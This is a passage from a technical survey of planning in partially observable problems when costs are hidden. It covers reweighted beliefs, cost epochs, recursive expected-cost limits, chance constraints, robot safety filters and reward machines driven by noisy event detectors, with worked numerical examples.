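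An exponential utility, U(total) = e^(λ · total)/λ, also allows a smaller summary, even when the cost is hidden. The exponential of a sum is a product, so e^(λ(past + future)) = e^(λ · past) · e^(λ · future). If the agent knew its past cost, this factor would multiply the value of every action equally and the agent could ignore it. When the past cost is hidden, it may be correlated with the hidden state, so the factor is larger for some states than for others. The agent can absorb it into a reweighted belief,

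μ̂(*y*) ∝ Σ e^(λ*s*) · μ(*y*, *s*),

where the sum runs over totals *s* and the results are scaled to add up to 1. The agent can update this belief without storing any totals:

μ̂′(*y′*) ∝ Σ e^(λ*z* · *c*(*x*, *y*, *a*)) · *q*(*x′*, *y′* | *x*, *y*, *a*) · μ̂(*y*).

This is the ordinary belief update with one extra factor, which gives more weight to hidden states in which the last step had a high cost. Control theorists, including James, Baras and Elliott in 1994, had already used this quantity, calling it the "information state" or "information vector". They derived it by switching to an artificial probability model. Bäuerle and Rieder derive it directly, by summing the totals out of the joint distribution.

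The machine is in good or bad mode and causes one unit of harm per operation in bad mode. After two operations and one "good" test result, the joint belief assigns probability 0.9 to (good, 0) and 0.1 to (bad, 2). With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 · e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 · e² = 0.739, so the reweighted belief assigns 0.549 to good and 0.451 to bad. The agent can run a third operation or skip it, which adds 0.3 to the total. Running it multiplies the expected exponential by 0.549 + 0.451 · e = 1.77, and skipping it multiplies it by e^0.3 = 1.35, so the agent should skip it.

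An agent that used its ordinary belief would calculate 0.9 + 0.1 · e = 1.17 for running the operation, and would run it. It would overlook that another unit of harm can occur only if the harm is already high, which is where the exponential penalises it most. The figure of 0.451 is a weight for making decisions, and the probability that the machine is bad is still 0.1.

The exponential utility that allows this smaller summary has constant risk aversion, so an agent with a known past cost of 100 makes the same choices as one with a known past cost of 0. Such a utility cannot represent a designer who becomes more cautious as a total approaches a limit. With a power utility, the agent's attitude to risk changes with its total, but the summary shrinks much less. Bäuerle and Rieder show that the agent can drop only the discount weight, by measuring its past total in units of the current step, and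 must keep the joint distribution.

Laschos and colleagues offer a compromise for utilities that are sums of several exponentials. The expected utility is then a sum of expected exponentials, so the agent can keep one reweighted belief for each. They rewrite the problem as one with several visible costs and a multivariate utility, a function of all the totals. With 10 hidden states and a total rounded to 1,000 levels, a joint distribution has 10,000 entries, while three reweighted beliefs have 30. If the sum of exponentials is within ε of the intended utility at every possible total, the best policy for the approximation is within 2ε of the best for the original. The method does not suit a hard cap on a continuous total, because no finite sum of exponentials can closely approximate a jump. It also requires a finite number of steps, states and observations, which the joint distribution does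 not.

A reweighted belief can also help an agent that has to learn its model. *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) uses one, called a risk belief, in an algorithm whose total shortfall against the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the agent can see the true hidden states after each episode.

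### Counting down to a limit

The construction has a finite version for hard limits on whole-number costs. In *Multi-Cost-Bounded Reachability Analysis of POMDPs*, Bork, Katoen and colleagues (2025) let a designer limit several totals at once. Each limit is either an upper one, such as "at most 60 units of energy", or a lower one, such as "more than 5 clean tiles". The agent succeeds if it reaches a target state while every limit is satisfied.

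They track the totals with a cost epoch, a list that records how much more of each quantity the agent can accumulate before the corresponding condition changes. The list starts at the thresholds, here (60, 5). If the agent spends 4 units of energy and cleans one tile, the epoch becomes (56, 4). When a step adds more to a total than its entry has left, the entry changes to ⊥ and stays there. For energy, ⊥ means the agent has exceeded the limit. For tiles, it means the agent has cleaned at least six and met the requirement.

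Counting down keeps the model finite. In a task with loops, the total cost could grow without limit, so a model that recorded it would need infinitely many states. The symbol ⊥ represents all totals beyond the threshold, because once the condition has changed, further costs do not affect it.

The unfolding then works as in the general construction, with the epoch as the objective variable. Bork and colleagues prove that, for every policy, the probability in the original model of reaching the target within the limits equals the probability in the unfolding of ever reaching a target state with a suitable epoch. The proof again matches the paths of the two models one to one.

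The unfolded problem no longer includes explicit costs. But no algorithm can solve the general problem of reaching a target in a POMDP, so Bork and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the highest probability of reaching it. A planner can find the exact answer if every action has a positive cost and the designer sets an upper limit on the total, because the agent can then take only a limited number of steps before exceeding it.

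### Two orders of construction

A planner usually converts a POMDP into a belief MDP, a fully observable model whose states are beliefs. For a problem with cost limits, the planner could add the epochs first and then form beliefs over pairs of state and epoch, or it could form beliefs over environment states first and then attach one epoch to each belief. The second order is attractive because it keeps the beliefs small.

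Bork and colleagues prove that the two orders give the same model, up to renaming, if the agent observes its costs, meaning that each observation can occur with only one cost. The agent can then add up its costs, so all the pairs it considers possible share the same epoch, and moving that epoch outside the belief loses no information.

The second order fails when costs are hidden. Suppose an action costs 2 in one possible state and 4 in another, and the agent sees the same observation either way. The step from the old belief to the new one then has no single cost to subtract. An epoch of 60 becomes either 58 or 56, and which one it becomes may be correlated with the hidden state. The planner therefore has to include the epoch in the belief.

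Visible costs also make the calculation faster. Accumulated costs never decrease, so a run never returns to an earlier epoch. A planner can therefore solve the exhausted epochs first and work back to the full budget, handling one small model at a time. On one of Bork and colleagues' problems, in which a rover schedules experiments on Mars, this method took about 12 seconds, while the full unfolding took over 400.

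### The robot in the hallway

Bork and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that must clean a hallway of six dirty tiles on 60 units of energy. It starts on the leftmost tile, and moving to the next tile always works and uses 1 unit. Each attempt to clean the current tile uses 2 or 4 units with equal probability and fails with probability 0.2, but the robot cannot tell whether an attempt has failed. The robot succeeds if it cleans all six tiles and leaves the last one without exceeding 60 units.

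An extension of Storm, a program for verifying probabilistic systems, computes bounds on the best probability of success. The lower bound comes from exploring part of the belief MDP and estimating the rest cautiously. The upper bound comes from replacing the beliefs with a finite grid and erring on the optimistic side. The bounds were 0.86 and 1 with the energy hidden, and 0.929 and 0.949 with it visible. The number of clean tiles stayed hidden in both versions.

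These intervals alone don't prove that seeing the energy helps, because the first contains the second. But the version with hidden energy is simple enough to solve by hand. The robot sees only its position, which it could work out from its own moves, so it learns nothing along the way, and any policy amounts to a fixed number of cleaning attempts for each tile.

The six moves use 6 units and leave 54 for cleaning. If *K* of *n* attempts cost 4 units instead of 2, cleaning costs 2*n* + 2*K*, so the energy lasts if *K* is at most 27 − *n*. A tile that gets *k* attempts is clean with probability 1 − 0.2^*k*, and the best plan spreads the attempts as evenly as possible. Failures and energy costs are independent, so the chance of success is the probability that every tile is clean times the probability that the energy lasts.

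| Cleaning attempts | All tiles clean | Energy lasts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| 15 | 0.864 | 0.996 | 0.860 |
| 16 | 0.892 | 0.962 | 0.858 |
| 17 | 0.922 | 0.834 | 0.769 |

The best plan makes 15 attempts, three on each of three tiles and two on each of the others, and succeeds with probability 0.860. The computed lower bound of 0.86 therefore matches the true value, while the upper bound of 1 is far too high. For the version with visible energy, one of Bork and colleagues' runs explored every reachable belief, so its value of 0.929 is exact. Seeing the energy raises the probability of success by about 7 percentage points.

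The fixed plan uses 51 units of energy on average and usually finishes with some left over, because it has to allow for a run of attempts that use more than usual. A robot that can see its energy level can use what is left over for extra attempts. It still doesn't know which tiles are clean, so it can only direct these attempts at the tiles it has tried least.

The benefit of seeing the totals varies widely across Bork and colleagues' other problems. Where this table gives a single number, the value is exact because the run explored every reachable belief.

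| Problem | Totals hidden | Totals visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway with 12 tiles and 120 units (only energy becomes visible) | 0.77 to 1 | 0.88 to 0.957 |
| Rover scheduling experiments on Mars | 0.353 to 0.853 | 0.861 |
| Robot crossing a river of unknown depth | 0 to 1 | 0.166 |
| Agent walking down a corridor with a limited number of position checks | 0.916 | 0.916 |

For the rover, the upper bound with hidden totals is below the value with visible ones, so seeing the totals certainly helps. In the corridor problem it makes no difference, because the only cost is 1 unit for each position check and the agent can count its own checks. For the river, the bounds with hidden totals are too wide to support any conclusion. Energy readings there would show the robot its remaining budget and, after it crosses deep water, whether the river is high, because that crossing uses 10 units when the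 river is high and 6 when it is not.

### Coarse readings

Many agents have a rough idea of their total. A robot might know that its battery is high, medium or low without knowing the exact charge. Bork and colleagues model this with cost levels, where the agent sees its total divided by a chosen width *d* and rounded up. With a budget of 60 and a width of 20, the levels cover totals of 1 to 20, 21 to 40 and 41 to 60, with a separate level for 0 and further levels beyond the limit. The agent sees the exact total if the width is 1, but if the width is 60, it sees only whether the total is above 0 and, later, whether it has exceeded the budget.

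Each state in the model also includes the amount the agent can still spend before the next change of level, and each observation includes the number of levels the agent has just crossed. The agent knows its level but is uncertain about its position within it. With levels of width 20, its belief covers at most 20 possible remainders instead of all the budgets from 0 to 60.

If the width of a level divides the limit exactly, the agent crosses the limit just as it enters a new level. Bork and colleagues prove that the designer can then count cost in levels, so a limit of 60 units becomes a limit of 3 levels. The agent observes every change of level, so the problem counts as one with visible costs and the faster method applies. In the six-tile hallway, their lower bounds rose as they made the levels finer. This suggests that more precise readings are worth more, although bounds cannot prove it.

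### Planning with and without cost observations

In 2016, Hou and colleagues compared hidden and visible costs for an agent that must reach a goal before its total cost exceeds a single threshold. The agent's belief covers pairs (*s*, θ) of an environment state and a remaining budget. If the agent sees its costs, it knows θ and also uses each observed cost to update its belief about the state. Hou and colleagues point out that most work on POMDPs does not specify whether the agent sees its costs, and that most algorithms ignore cost observations even when they are available.

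They adapted the standard method, which stores a single number for each plan and state, to store the plan's probability of success as a function of the remaining budget. If a plan is certain to reach the goal from some state at a cost of 4, the function is 0 below 4 and 1 from there on. Such functions are flat between jumps, so the planner needs to record only the jumps. A search restricted to beliefs the agent can reach was still far more effective. On random problems with 100 states and a threshold of 1.5 times the minimum cost of a guaranteed route, it solved all 50 instances, while the adapted method solved at most 10% of them within ten minutes.

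On these problems, seeing the costs raised the average probability of success from 0.205 to 0.214 and the average running time from 3.9 to 8.7 seconds. Planning takes longer with visible costs because the planner must prepare a response to every possible reading. With a tighter threshold, the average probability of success rose from 0.160 to 0.163. In a taxi problem built from real data, there was no difference in the results, though the search finished only half of the instances.

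Hou and colleagues assume that even an agent that cannot see its costs notices when it exceeds the threshold, and stops. This assumption does not affect the best achievable probability of success, because a run that exceeds the threshold has already failed. An agent without this signal can act as if it still had some budget left, and it will succeed in exactly the same runs. A signal at a lower limit could make a difference, because the agent could still act on it. For example, a hallway robot that heard a signal when the last tile became clean could stop cleaning at once and save its energy for leaving.

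### Tail risk

A cap ignores how far a failed run exceeds the limit. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes this into account. At level α, it is the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. If the total is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, the mean is 1, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5, because half of the worst fifth of outcomes cost 10 and the other half cost nothing. A general formula is

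CVaR(total) = min over *w* of [*w* + E[max(total − *w*, 0)] / α].

For each fixed *w*, the expectation on the right is an expected utility of the total, where U is flat up to *w* and then rises linearly. A planner can therefore use the joint distribution of hidden state and total to find the best policy for each *w*, and then choose the best *w*.

Recent planners often measure risk in the agent's estimate of the total cost rather than in the true total. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR to the sum of costs over a run and uses a simplified model to calculate bounds on this value, so that the planner can discard poor actions quickly. But the cost of each step is already an average over the agent's belief, so the measure captures the risk that later observations will raise the agent's estimate and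 leaves out the risk that the true total is much higher than that estimate.

The same two researchers address uncertainty about the current state in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026). The planner measures each step's cost by its CVaR over the belief instead of its average, and minimises the expected sum of these CVaRs.

Two versions of a machine that runs two operations without feedback show how the measures differ. In the first, the machine is either good or bad throughout, with equal probability, and a bad machine causes 1 unit of harm per operation. In the second, each operation independently causes 1 unit of harm with probability 0.5. All figures are for α = 0.5.

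| | CVaR of the true total | CVaR of the sum of average costs | Sum of the CVaRs of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting fault | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent faults | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The true total is riskier with a lasting fault than with independent faults, because a lasting fault makes the harm from the two operations occur together. Neither of the other measures reflects this difference. Averaging over the belief first replaces the uncertain harm at each step with a fixed 0.5, so no tail remains. Taking the worst half at each step treats independent faults as if they always coincided.

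The step-by-step measure is much easier to compute. The agent needs only a belief about the environment state, and a designer can adapt any existing planner that minimises expected cost by changing how it calculates each step's cost. Pariente and Indelman represent the belief by a finite sample of weighted states. Given that sample, the error from simulating future beliefs has a bound that does not depend on α, but the error from the sample itself grows in proportion to 1/α. An alternative method applies CVaR to the value of the next belief at every step. Its error bounds gain a factor of 1/α with each step, so they soon become useless for small α or long tasks.

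This measure suits a designer who wants the agent to avoid dangerous moments, but it cannot enforce a limit on accumulated harm. In the reactor, the stairs have a CVaR of 3 at every α, and the lift has a higher CVaR at any α below 1. A robot that minimises the CVaR of its next dose therefore always takes the stairs. After the second corridor, the stairs give it a 0.5 chance of staying within its limit, whereas the lift would give it a 0.6 chance.

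## Limits on expected cost and on the chance of failure: keeping a remaining budget

A designer can limit the harm an agent does in three ways. A limit on realised cost caps the total for each run, a limit on expected cost caps the average total over all possible runs, and a chance constraint caps the probability that a run ever fails. The agent can keep a remaining budget in all three cases. Its realised cost may be hidden, but it can compute its expected cost and its probability of failure from its history if its model is right.

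The machine is equally likely to be good or bad, and if it is bad, each operation causes one unit of harm. No sensor detects the harm, and the agent has run two operations.

| Limit on | Condition | Used up after two operations |
|---|---|---|
| Realised cost | total harm is at most *B* in every run | 0 or 2 units, and the agent cannot tell which |
| Expected cost | average total harm is at most *ĉ* | 1 unit |
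| Chance of failure | probability of any harm is at most Δ | 0.5 |

If 80% of such machines are bad, the true expected harm is 1.6 units and the true chance of harm is 0.8. Without feedback, the agent cannot discover this error.

### Limits on realised cost

Even an agent that fully observes its environment needs the remaining budget in its state. Milosevic and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem in which the budget is 1. The agent first chooses between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 1, and both lead to the same state *x*. In *x*, a risky action costs 1, which stays within the budget only if the first action cost 0. A rule based only on the current state and action can't distinguish the two cases, so it either forbids the risky action when the budget allows it or permits it when the budget doesn't. Adding the remaining budget to the state lets the rule treat the two cases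 differently.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must stay within budget at every moment, with probability 1. This requirement, called an anytime constraint, suits resources such as fuel, because a car stops when its tank is empty even if its average fuel use is within budget. They prove that policies that ignore past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose the budget is 1, and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. In the second step, one action costs 1 and earns 100, while the other costs and earns nothing. An agent that remembers the first cost can earn 100 half the time, but one that doesn't must always refuse the 100 to be sure of staying within budget.

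McMahan and Zhu add the total cost so far to the state. They build the enlarged model forwards from the start and include only totals that the agent can reach through actions that are certain not to exceed the budget. Solving the problem is still NP-hard, because the knapsack problem is a special case in which the agent decides at each step whether to take an item, the reward is the item's value, the cost is its weight, and the budget is the bag's capacity. With two budgets, even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard. Efficient algorithms exist if the designer lets the agent exceed the budget slightly and no single cost is too large.

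*Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (Vora, Grussing and colleagues, 2023) addresses maintenance planning for parts of a building whose condition the agent learns only by inspecting or repairing them. Each action has a known price, so the agent always knows what it has spent.

If the costs are hidden, an anytime constraint requires the agent to plan for the highest total cost consistent with its history. The reactor robot, which may absorb at most 6 units of radiation, would have to take the first corridor and the stairs, because every other route could exceed the limit.

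### Limits on expected cost

A constrained POMDP adds a cost C(*s*, *a*) and a limit *ĉ* to an ordinary POMDP. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

V_C(*b*₀) ≤ *ĉ*,

where V_C(*b*₀) is the expected discounted sum of costs from the initial belief *b*₀. The limit applies only once, at the start. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, object that a policy can satisfy it and still behave badly later.

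In their example, a rover can drive through a tunnel that is rocky with probability 0.5. Rocks damage its wheels at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. As the rover approaches, a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports whether there are rocks. The expected cost of entering is 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of none. Both reports are equally likely, so a rover that always enters has an expected cost of 5, which meets the limit, and earns 12. Committing to another route at the start also has an expected cost of 5 but earns only 10, so always entering is optimal.

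Half the time, then, the rover enters a tunnel that it believes is probably rocky, although it could still choose an action within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". The policy is correct under the definition because the low expected cost after a good report offsets the high expected cost after a bad one. It is acceptable if the limit is meant to control the average repair bill across many rovers, but not if it is meant to make each rover act safely on what it knows.

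Replanning during the run creates a different problem. A rover that receives a report of rocks and applies the limit of 5 afresh will turn away from the tunnel. Its original plan assumed that it would enter, so it did not take the other route at the start, which would have been better than turning away. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, replanning reduced the average reward in this example from 12 to 6.12.

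### A budget that follows the history

Ho and colleagues solve this by applying the limit at every history the agent can reach. Let C(*b*, *a*) be the expected cost of action *a* under belief *b*. The cost that the agent has charged to its budget by step *t* is

W(*h*ₜ) = Σ γ^τ · C(*b*_τ, *a*_τ),

where the sum runs over the steps τ before *t*. A policy is admissible if W(*h*ₜ) + γ^*t* · V_C(*b*ₜ) ≤ *ĉ* at every reachable history. The agent can check this with a remaining budget *d* that it updates after each action:

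*d*(*h*₀) = *ĉ*, and *d*(*h*ₜ₊₁) = [*d*(*h*ₜ) − C(*b*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] / γ.

The agent must always follow a policy whose expected future cost is at most *d*. Dividing by γ restates the budget in units of the current step, because later costs are discounted. In the rover example, approaching the tunnel costs nothing, so *d* is still 5 when the sensor reports rocks. Entering would cost 8, so the rover may not enter.

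The belief alone does not determine the remaining budget *d*. In a standard test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it before opening one. In Ho and colleagues' version, each listen uses 1 unit of the budget. Suppose the budget starts at 3 and there is no discounting. After hearing the tiger once from each door, the agent again gives each door a probability of 0.5, as it did at the start. But its remaining budget has fallen from 3 to 1, so it can listen only once more.

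A planner needs to track only the pair (*b*, *d*). The next pair depends only on the current pair, the action and the observation, so the planner can use a Bellman equation again. Randomising also becomes unnecessary. In an ordinary constrained POMDP, the best policy may mix one plan that exceeds the limit with another that stays below it. Under the recursive limit, every action that a policy might randomly choose must be admissible, so the agent can take the best of them.

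The budget *d* records charges, which can differ from the agent's latest estimate of the harm so far. Each charge is based on the agent's belief when it acts and is not revised after later observations. Suppose the charges add up to 1 unit of harm after two operations of the machine. If a test that is right 90% of the time then gives a "bad" reading, the agent's estimate of the harm so far rises to 1.8 units, but the charges stay at 1. With a limit of 2, the agent may run a third operation, because its expected harm of 0.9 fits within the remaining budget of 1, even though the expected total is then 2.7. After a "good" reading, the charges are too high, because they stay at 1 unit while the estimate falls to 0.2.

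These errors cancel out on average over all runs, so the limit set at the start still holds. If the budget should follow the latest estimate, the agent must track both its belief and the expected cost so far given each possible hidden state. This takes much less memory than tracking the full distribution of the total cost, which is unnecessary because the limit applies only to the average.

### What the recursive limit costs

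Ho and colleagues compared their planner, ARCS, with existing planners for constrained POMDPs. One of these, CGCP, finds nearly optimal policies for the initial limit. They also tested a version of CGCP that replanned at every step with an updated belief and budget. This version had 300 seconds for each action, while every other planner had 300 seconds in total. They simulated each policy 1,000 times, or 100 times for the replanning version, and counted a run as a violation if *d* ever fell below zero.

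| Problem | CGCP: violations | CGCP: reward | Replanning: violations | Replanning: reward | ARCS: violations | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover example | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger, limit 3 | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | 0% | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, 7 rocks | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 0% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, 8 rocks | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 0% | 6.61 |
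| Three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 0% | 1.03 |

In the three-tunnel problem, the tunnel with the highest reward is rocky with probability 0.8. The CGCP policy drove through it 51% of the time even after observing rocks, while the ARCS policy never did.

The violation rates measure how often individual runs exceeded the limit under CGCP, which limits only the expected cost. Its average cost stayed close to the limit in these problems, so the rates do not show that it failed at its own task. ARCS earns less reward both because its limit is stricter and because its search is harder. To separate these effects, Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, so that every policy was admissible. In the tiger problem, ARCS could then guarantee a reward of only −1.4, while a standard planner without limits guaranteed 1.93. The best policy there keeps returning to the same few beliefs, and ARCS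 has to treat each return as a new situation because the remaining budget has changed.

In the rover example, ARCS earns its 10 by taking the other route at the start, without waiting for the sensor reading. Recursive limits can therefore give an agent a reason to avoid gathering information, a problem that also arises when a designer scores an agent's beliefs.

### Limits on the chance of failure

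A chance constraint requires the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to be at most Δ. Let *r*(*b*) be the probability that belief *b* gives to unsafe states. The probability of failing now or later under a given policy, often called the execution risk, is

ER(*b*) = *r*(*b*) + (1 − *r*(*b*)) · Σ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*, safe) · ER(*b*ₒ),

where the sum runs over observations. To obtain *b*ₒ, the planner removes the unsafe states from *b*, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then updates for action *a* and observation *o*. It has to remove the unsafe states because a run can fail for the first time only once.

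This is again the joint belief, where the objective variable is a single bit that records whether the run has failed. The belief *b*ₒ is the part of the joint belief in which the bit is still 0, scaled up to sum to 1. The agent need not know that it has been safe. It uses *b*ₒ only to calculate risk, and if rewards continue after an unnoticed failure, it still needs the ordinary belief to predict them.

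Suppose a machine is bad with probability 0.5, and each operation of a bad machine causes an accident with probability 0.2. The designer allows a total accident risk of Δ = 0.25. If the next operation has accident risk *r* and no accident occurs, the remaining budget is (Δ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

| Operation | Chance that the machine is bad, given no accident so far | Risk of this operation | Risk budget before it |
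|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.089 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.068 | 0.008 |

The agent can run three operations, with a total risk of 0.244, but not a fourth. If it kept the chance of a bad machine at 0.5 after each safe operation, it would calculate a risk of 0.271 for three operations and stop after two. This overstates the risk because each safe operation is evidence that the machine is good.

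When the agent receives observations, its risk has to stay within the remaining budget only on average over those observations. A planner can therefore accept a high risk after one observation and offset it with a low risk after another, just as the rover does with expected cost. Ho and colleagues suggest that chance constraints would also benefit from recursive limits.

### Discarding plans that are too risky

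RAO*, a planner that Santana and colleagues introduced in 2016, searches forwards through the beliefs the agent could reach. According to *Vulcan* (2018), RAO* guides this search with separate estimates of future reward and future risk, and explicitly calculates the execution risk of its plans. The risk estimate must never exceed the true risk. A planner can then discard an action as soon as the risk already found, plus the estimate for everything unexplored, exceeds Δ.

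A simple estimate uses the immediate risk. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) relies on the fact that *r*(*b*) is never greater than ER(*b*), because the chance of failing now or later includes the chance of failing now. A planner that looks one step ahead can therefore discard an action if

*r*(*b*) + (1 − *r*(*b*)) · Σ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*, safe) · *r*(*b*ₒ) > Δ.

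If the limit is 0.25 and an action leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.3, the planner need not examine what happens afterwards.

A planner that uses low estimates of risk can safely discard plans whose estimates exceed the limit, but it can't safely approve the rest. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) describes what can go wrong if RAO* stops early. The search may not have reached a dangerous state, and the simplest estimate puts the risk from that state at 0, so a plan that breaks the limit can appear to satisfy it. The paper's alternative planner, RAMCP, keeps an upper bound on the lowest risk the agent can achieve. It then chooses probabilities for its actions by solving a linear program over the explored part of the tree.

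*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) uses a stricter rule. The planner samples future beliefs and keeps an action only if every sampled belief that follows it satisfies the safety condition. When a new sample breaks the condition, the planner deletes the action and corrects the values above it in the tree. The tree therefore contains only safe actions whenever the search stops. Methods that turn the safety limit into an adjustable penalty satisfy it only as search time approaches infinity. The guarantee covers only the sampled beliefs, so an action in the tree may still carry a danger that no sample has revealed.

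### Safety filters for uncertain robots

Tree search may be too slow to keep a moving robot safe. A safety filter takes another controller's command and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot out of danger. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, build one for robots whose exact position is unknown. They represent the belief by particles, each a possible position. A function gives every position a safety margin, which is negative in the unsafe region. Each particle stores its position and its lowest margin since the last measurement. The particles therefore form a sampled joint belief over position and lowest margin, and the lowest margin is the objective variable.

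The filter ranks the particles by their lowest margin and sets aside roughly the worst fraction δ. It then changes the original command as little as possible while keeping all the other particles safe. Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction, which turns a ranking of independent samples into a probability bound. They prove that the robot stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least 1 − δ, and through *M* measurement intervals with probability at least (1 − δ)^*M*.

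The proof assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, that the margin function would support a safe controller if the robot could see its position, and that the filter can always find a suitable command. It also assumes that a measurement never turns an acceptably safe belief into an unsafe one. A surprising measurement could do this by shifting most of the probability into the unsafe region, although Vahs and colleagues did not see it happen in their simulations or hardware tests.

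The filter resets the lowest margin at every measurement and carries no risk budget from one interval to the next, so its guarantee weakens over time. With δ = 0.01, it falls to about 0.61 after 50 measurements, or ten seconds at five measurements per second. A guarantee of 0.95 over the same period needs a δ of about 0.001 and nearly 1,000 particles. In 100 simulations of each of two navigation problems with δ = 0.01, the robot did much better than this bound, avoiding the unsafe region in 100% and 98% of runs with the filter, compared with 3% and 41% for the same controller without it.

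Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, consider a robot that observes its own state but is uncertain about a fixed fact, such as the position of a slot into which it must push a box. Their controller plans a short distance ahead and records the lowest safety margin along each possible path. It requires the average of this margin over the worst fraction α of outcomes to be at least 0, which is a limit on CVaR. If the controller solves this problem exactly, the planned path is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Over *T* successive plans, the guaranteed probability of safety is 1 − *T*α. At α = 0.1, it reaches zero after ten plans, which cover half a second of the robot's movement.

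The controller that Enwerem and colleagues tested solves the problem only approximately, by sampling paths and penalising violations, so even the guarantee for a single plan does not strictly apply to it. In 11 simulated trials per setting, it inserted the box 6 times at α = 0.5, 8 times at α = 0.1 and 9 times at α = 0.05. The box hit its surroundings in 3 trials at α = 0.5 and in none at the stricter settings. These samples are small. The controller also represents its belief with only 16 particles, so at α = 0.05 the "worst 5%" of outcomes is a single particle.

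## Task progress inferred from noisy event detectors

A reward machine moves from one stage of a task to the next when it receives an event such as "picked up coffee". A sensor, an image classifier or a model that answers questions about pictures has to detect these events, and all of these make mistakes. A single false report can leave the agent wrong about its progress for the rest of the run.

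### A known task and an unreliable detector

In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues assume that a designer has written a reward machine and that a true labelling function determines which events occur, and therefore which rewards the machine gives. The agent knows the machine but cannot access the labelling function. Instead it has a detector that takes the agent's history and returns an estimate, which may be a list of events, a probability for each possible set of events, or a prediction of the machine's state. The agent sees its true rewards during training but not afterwards, so the finished policy has to rely on observations and the detector.

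Their first theorem is that this problem is a POMDP over pairs (*s*, *u*) of environment state and machine state. Each pair is the joint hidden state from the general construction, with *u* as the objective variable.

The detector does not appear in this POMDP. The second theorem is that replacing one detector with another does not change optimal behaviour. A detector computes its output from the history, which the agent already has, so an agent with a poor detector could in principle compute a better one's output itself. A better detector can make a good policy easier to learn, but it cannot raise the best achievable return. This does not apply to a device that measures something the agent cannot otherwise observe, because its readings are new observations and belong in the history.

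By the third theorem, seeing the true labels can help in a POMDP but not in an MDP. In an MDP, the label of a step depends only on *s*, *a* and *s′*, all of which the agent observes, so its history already determines every label. Any policy that reacts to labels therefore has an equivalent that reacts to states and actions.

In a POMDP, the same history can occur with different labels. Li and colleagues give an example with two hidden states that look identical. The environment starts in either state with equal probability and stays there. The agent has two actions, and a different one earns 1 in each state while the other earns nothing. A certain event occurs at every step in the first state and never in the second. An agent that sees the labels knows the state after one step and earns 1 at every step after that. An agent that does not see them can only guess, and earns 0.5 per step on average.

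The result for MDPs describes the best policy, not what the agent knows at the start. The mining robot does not know which cells give reward until it has learned this from training on true rewards. Until then, an estimate of its progress must account for the fact that these cells stay the same from one dig to the next.

### Three ways to estimate progress

Li and colleagues split the work between a module that estimates the reward machine's state and a policy that chooses an action from the history and this estimate. An agent could instead ignore the reward machine and feed its whole history into a network with memory. Li and colleagues compare three estimators.

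The **Naive** method treats the detector's most likely label as true and uses it to update the machine's state. Li and colleagues called this thresholding in 2022. The estimate is always a single machine state, with no record of how uncertain it was.

**Independent Belief Updating (IBU)** keeps a probability *b*(*u*) for each machine state. If *D*(σ) is the detector's probability that σ is the set of events that occurred at this step, the new belief is

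*b′*(*u′*) = Σ *D*(σ) · *b*(*u*),

where the sum runs over the pairs (*u*, σ) for which σ moves the machine from *u* to *u′*. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the events of this step are independent of the events that brought the machine to *u*.

**Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM)** predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history. A designer can build this predictor by training a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, on histories paired with the true machine states.

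Li and colleagues call an estimator consistent if some ideal detector would let it compute the correct probability of every machine state after every history. All three estimators are consistent in an MDP, because the ideal detector can reproduce the true labels, but only TDM is consistent in a POMDP. Naive fails whenever the correct probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

IBU fails because it cannot revise its estimates of what happened at earlier steps. Suppose a machine advances permanently when an event first occurs, and the event occurs at every step in one of two equally likely hidden states and never in the other. After an uninformative observation, the probability that the machine has advanced is 0.5. If the next observation reveals the state in which the event never occurs, this probability should drop to 0. Under IBU it stays at 0.5 or more whatever the detector outputs, because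 the machine has no transition out of the advanced state. A joint belief over environment state and machine state would correct this, just as a "good" test result lowered the estimate of harm already done by the faulty machine.

### Digging twice in the same place

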